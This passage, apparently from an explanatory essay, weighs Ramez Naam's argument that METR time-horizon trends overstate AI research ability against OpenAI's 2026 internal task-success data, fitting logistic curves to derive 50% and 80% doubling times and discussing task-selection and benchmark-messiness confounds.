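In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that all of these trends overstate what AI can do in real research. He uses records that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. After an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, the models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* curve was more than 100 times too high.

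Some gap was predictable because METR's human testers were skilled but often new to the particular problem, and someone who knew the code well might have finished up to ten times faster. A constant 33-fold gap would leave the growth rate unchanged but delay each milestone by about 18 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or by almost three years if it doubles every seven. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

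OpenAI's published data allow a rough check. In the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. If we place the two groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw a logistic curve through them for each month, the horizons are:

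| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same records therefore support both sides. The length of tasks that models complete with 80% success grew as slowly as Naam argues, while the length at 50% success grew faster than METR's old seven-month doubling trend but slower than its latest one. The two rates differ because success improved much more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve relating success to task length.

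The 80% result is much less certain, because it requires extending a curve fitted to tasks that take several hours down to tasks that take a few minutes. The October curve gives about 88% for a seven-minute task, close to the 86% that OpenAI recorded for tasks under 15 minutes. But if we assume that one request in ten was impossible regardless of its length, the doubling time at 80% success falls from 19 months to about 9, while at 50% it falls only from 5 months to about 4.

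According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warned that its researchers might also have delegated a different set of tasks as the models improved. The success rates understate the improvement if researchers chose harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to choose tasks that suit AI. Success in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models, so a shift between such categories could change the average even if the models did not change.

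Benjamin Todd earlier answered the general objection that real work is messier than a benchmark by citing METR's messiness ratings of its own tasks. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. This supports a constant gap between cleaner and messier tasks, but none of them was as messy as original research. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that every task was scored automatically, none involved working with other agents, and few penalised mistakes.

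METR's November update included some tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One round of results isn't enough to tell whether ability on such tasks is growing more slowly or just started lower.

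OpenAI's models also kept improving on standard benchmarks. On the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, so 16.4 points a year would mean a doubling every 3.7 months. On researchers' own tasks, the doubling time was about 5 months at 50% success and 19 months at 80%.

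These rates describe largely the same series of models, trained with the same compute and methods, so the choice of metric, threshold and tasks can change the apparent pace several-fold without any change in κ. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure gives equal units of AI ability, so a steady doubling on one scale may be a slowdown or an acceleration on another. To test the exponent itself, researchers would need one recipe's success rates on the same research tasks at several compute budgets. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published that comparison.
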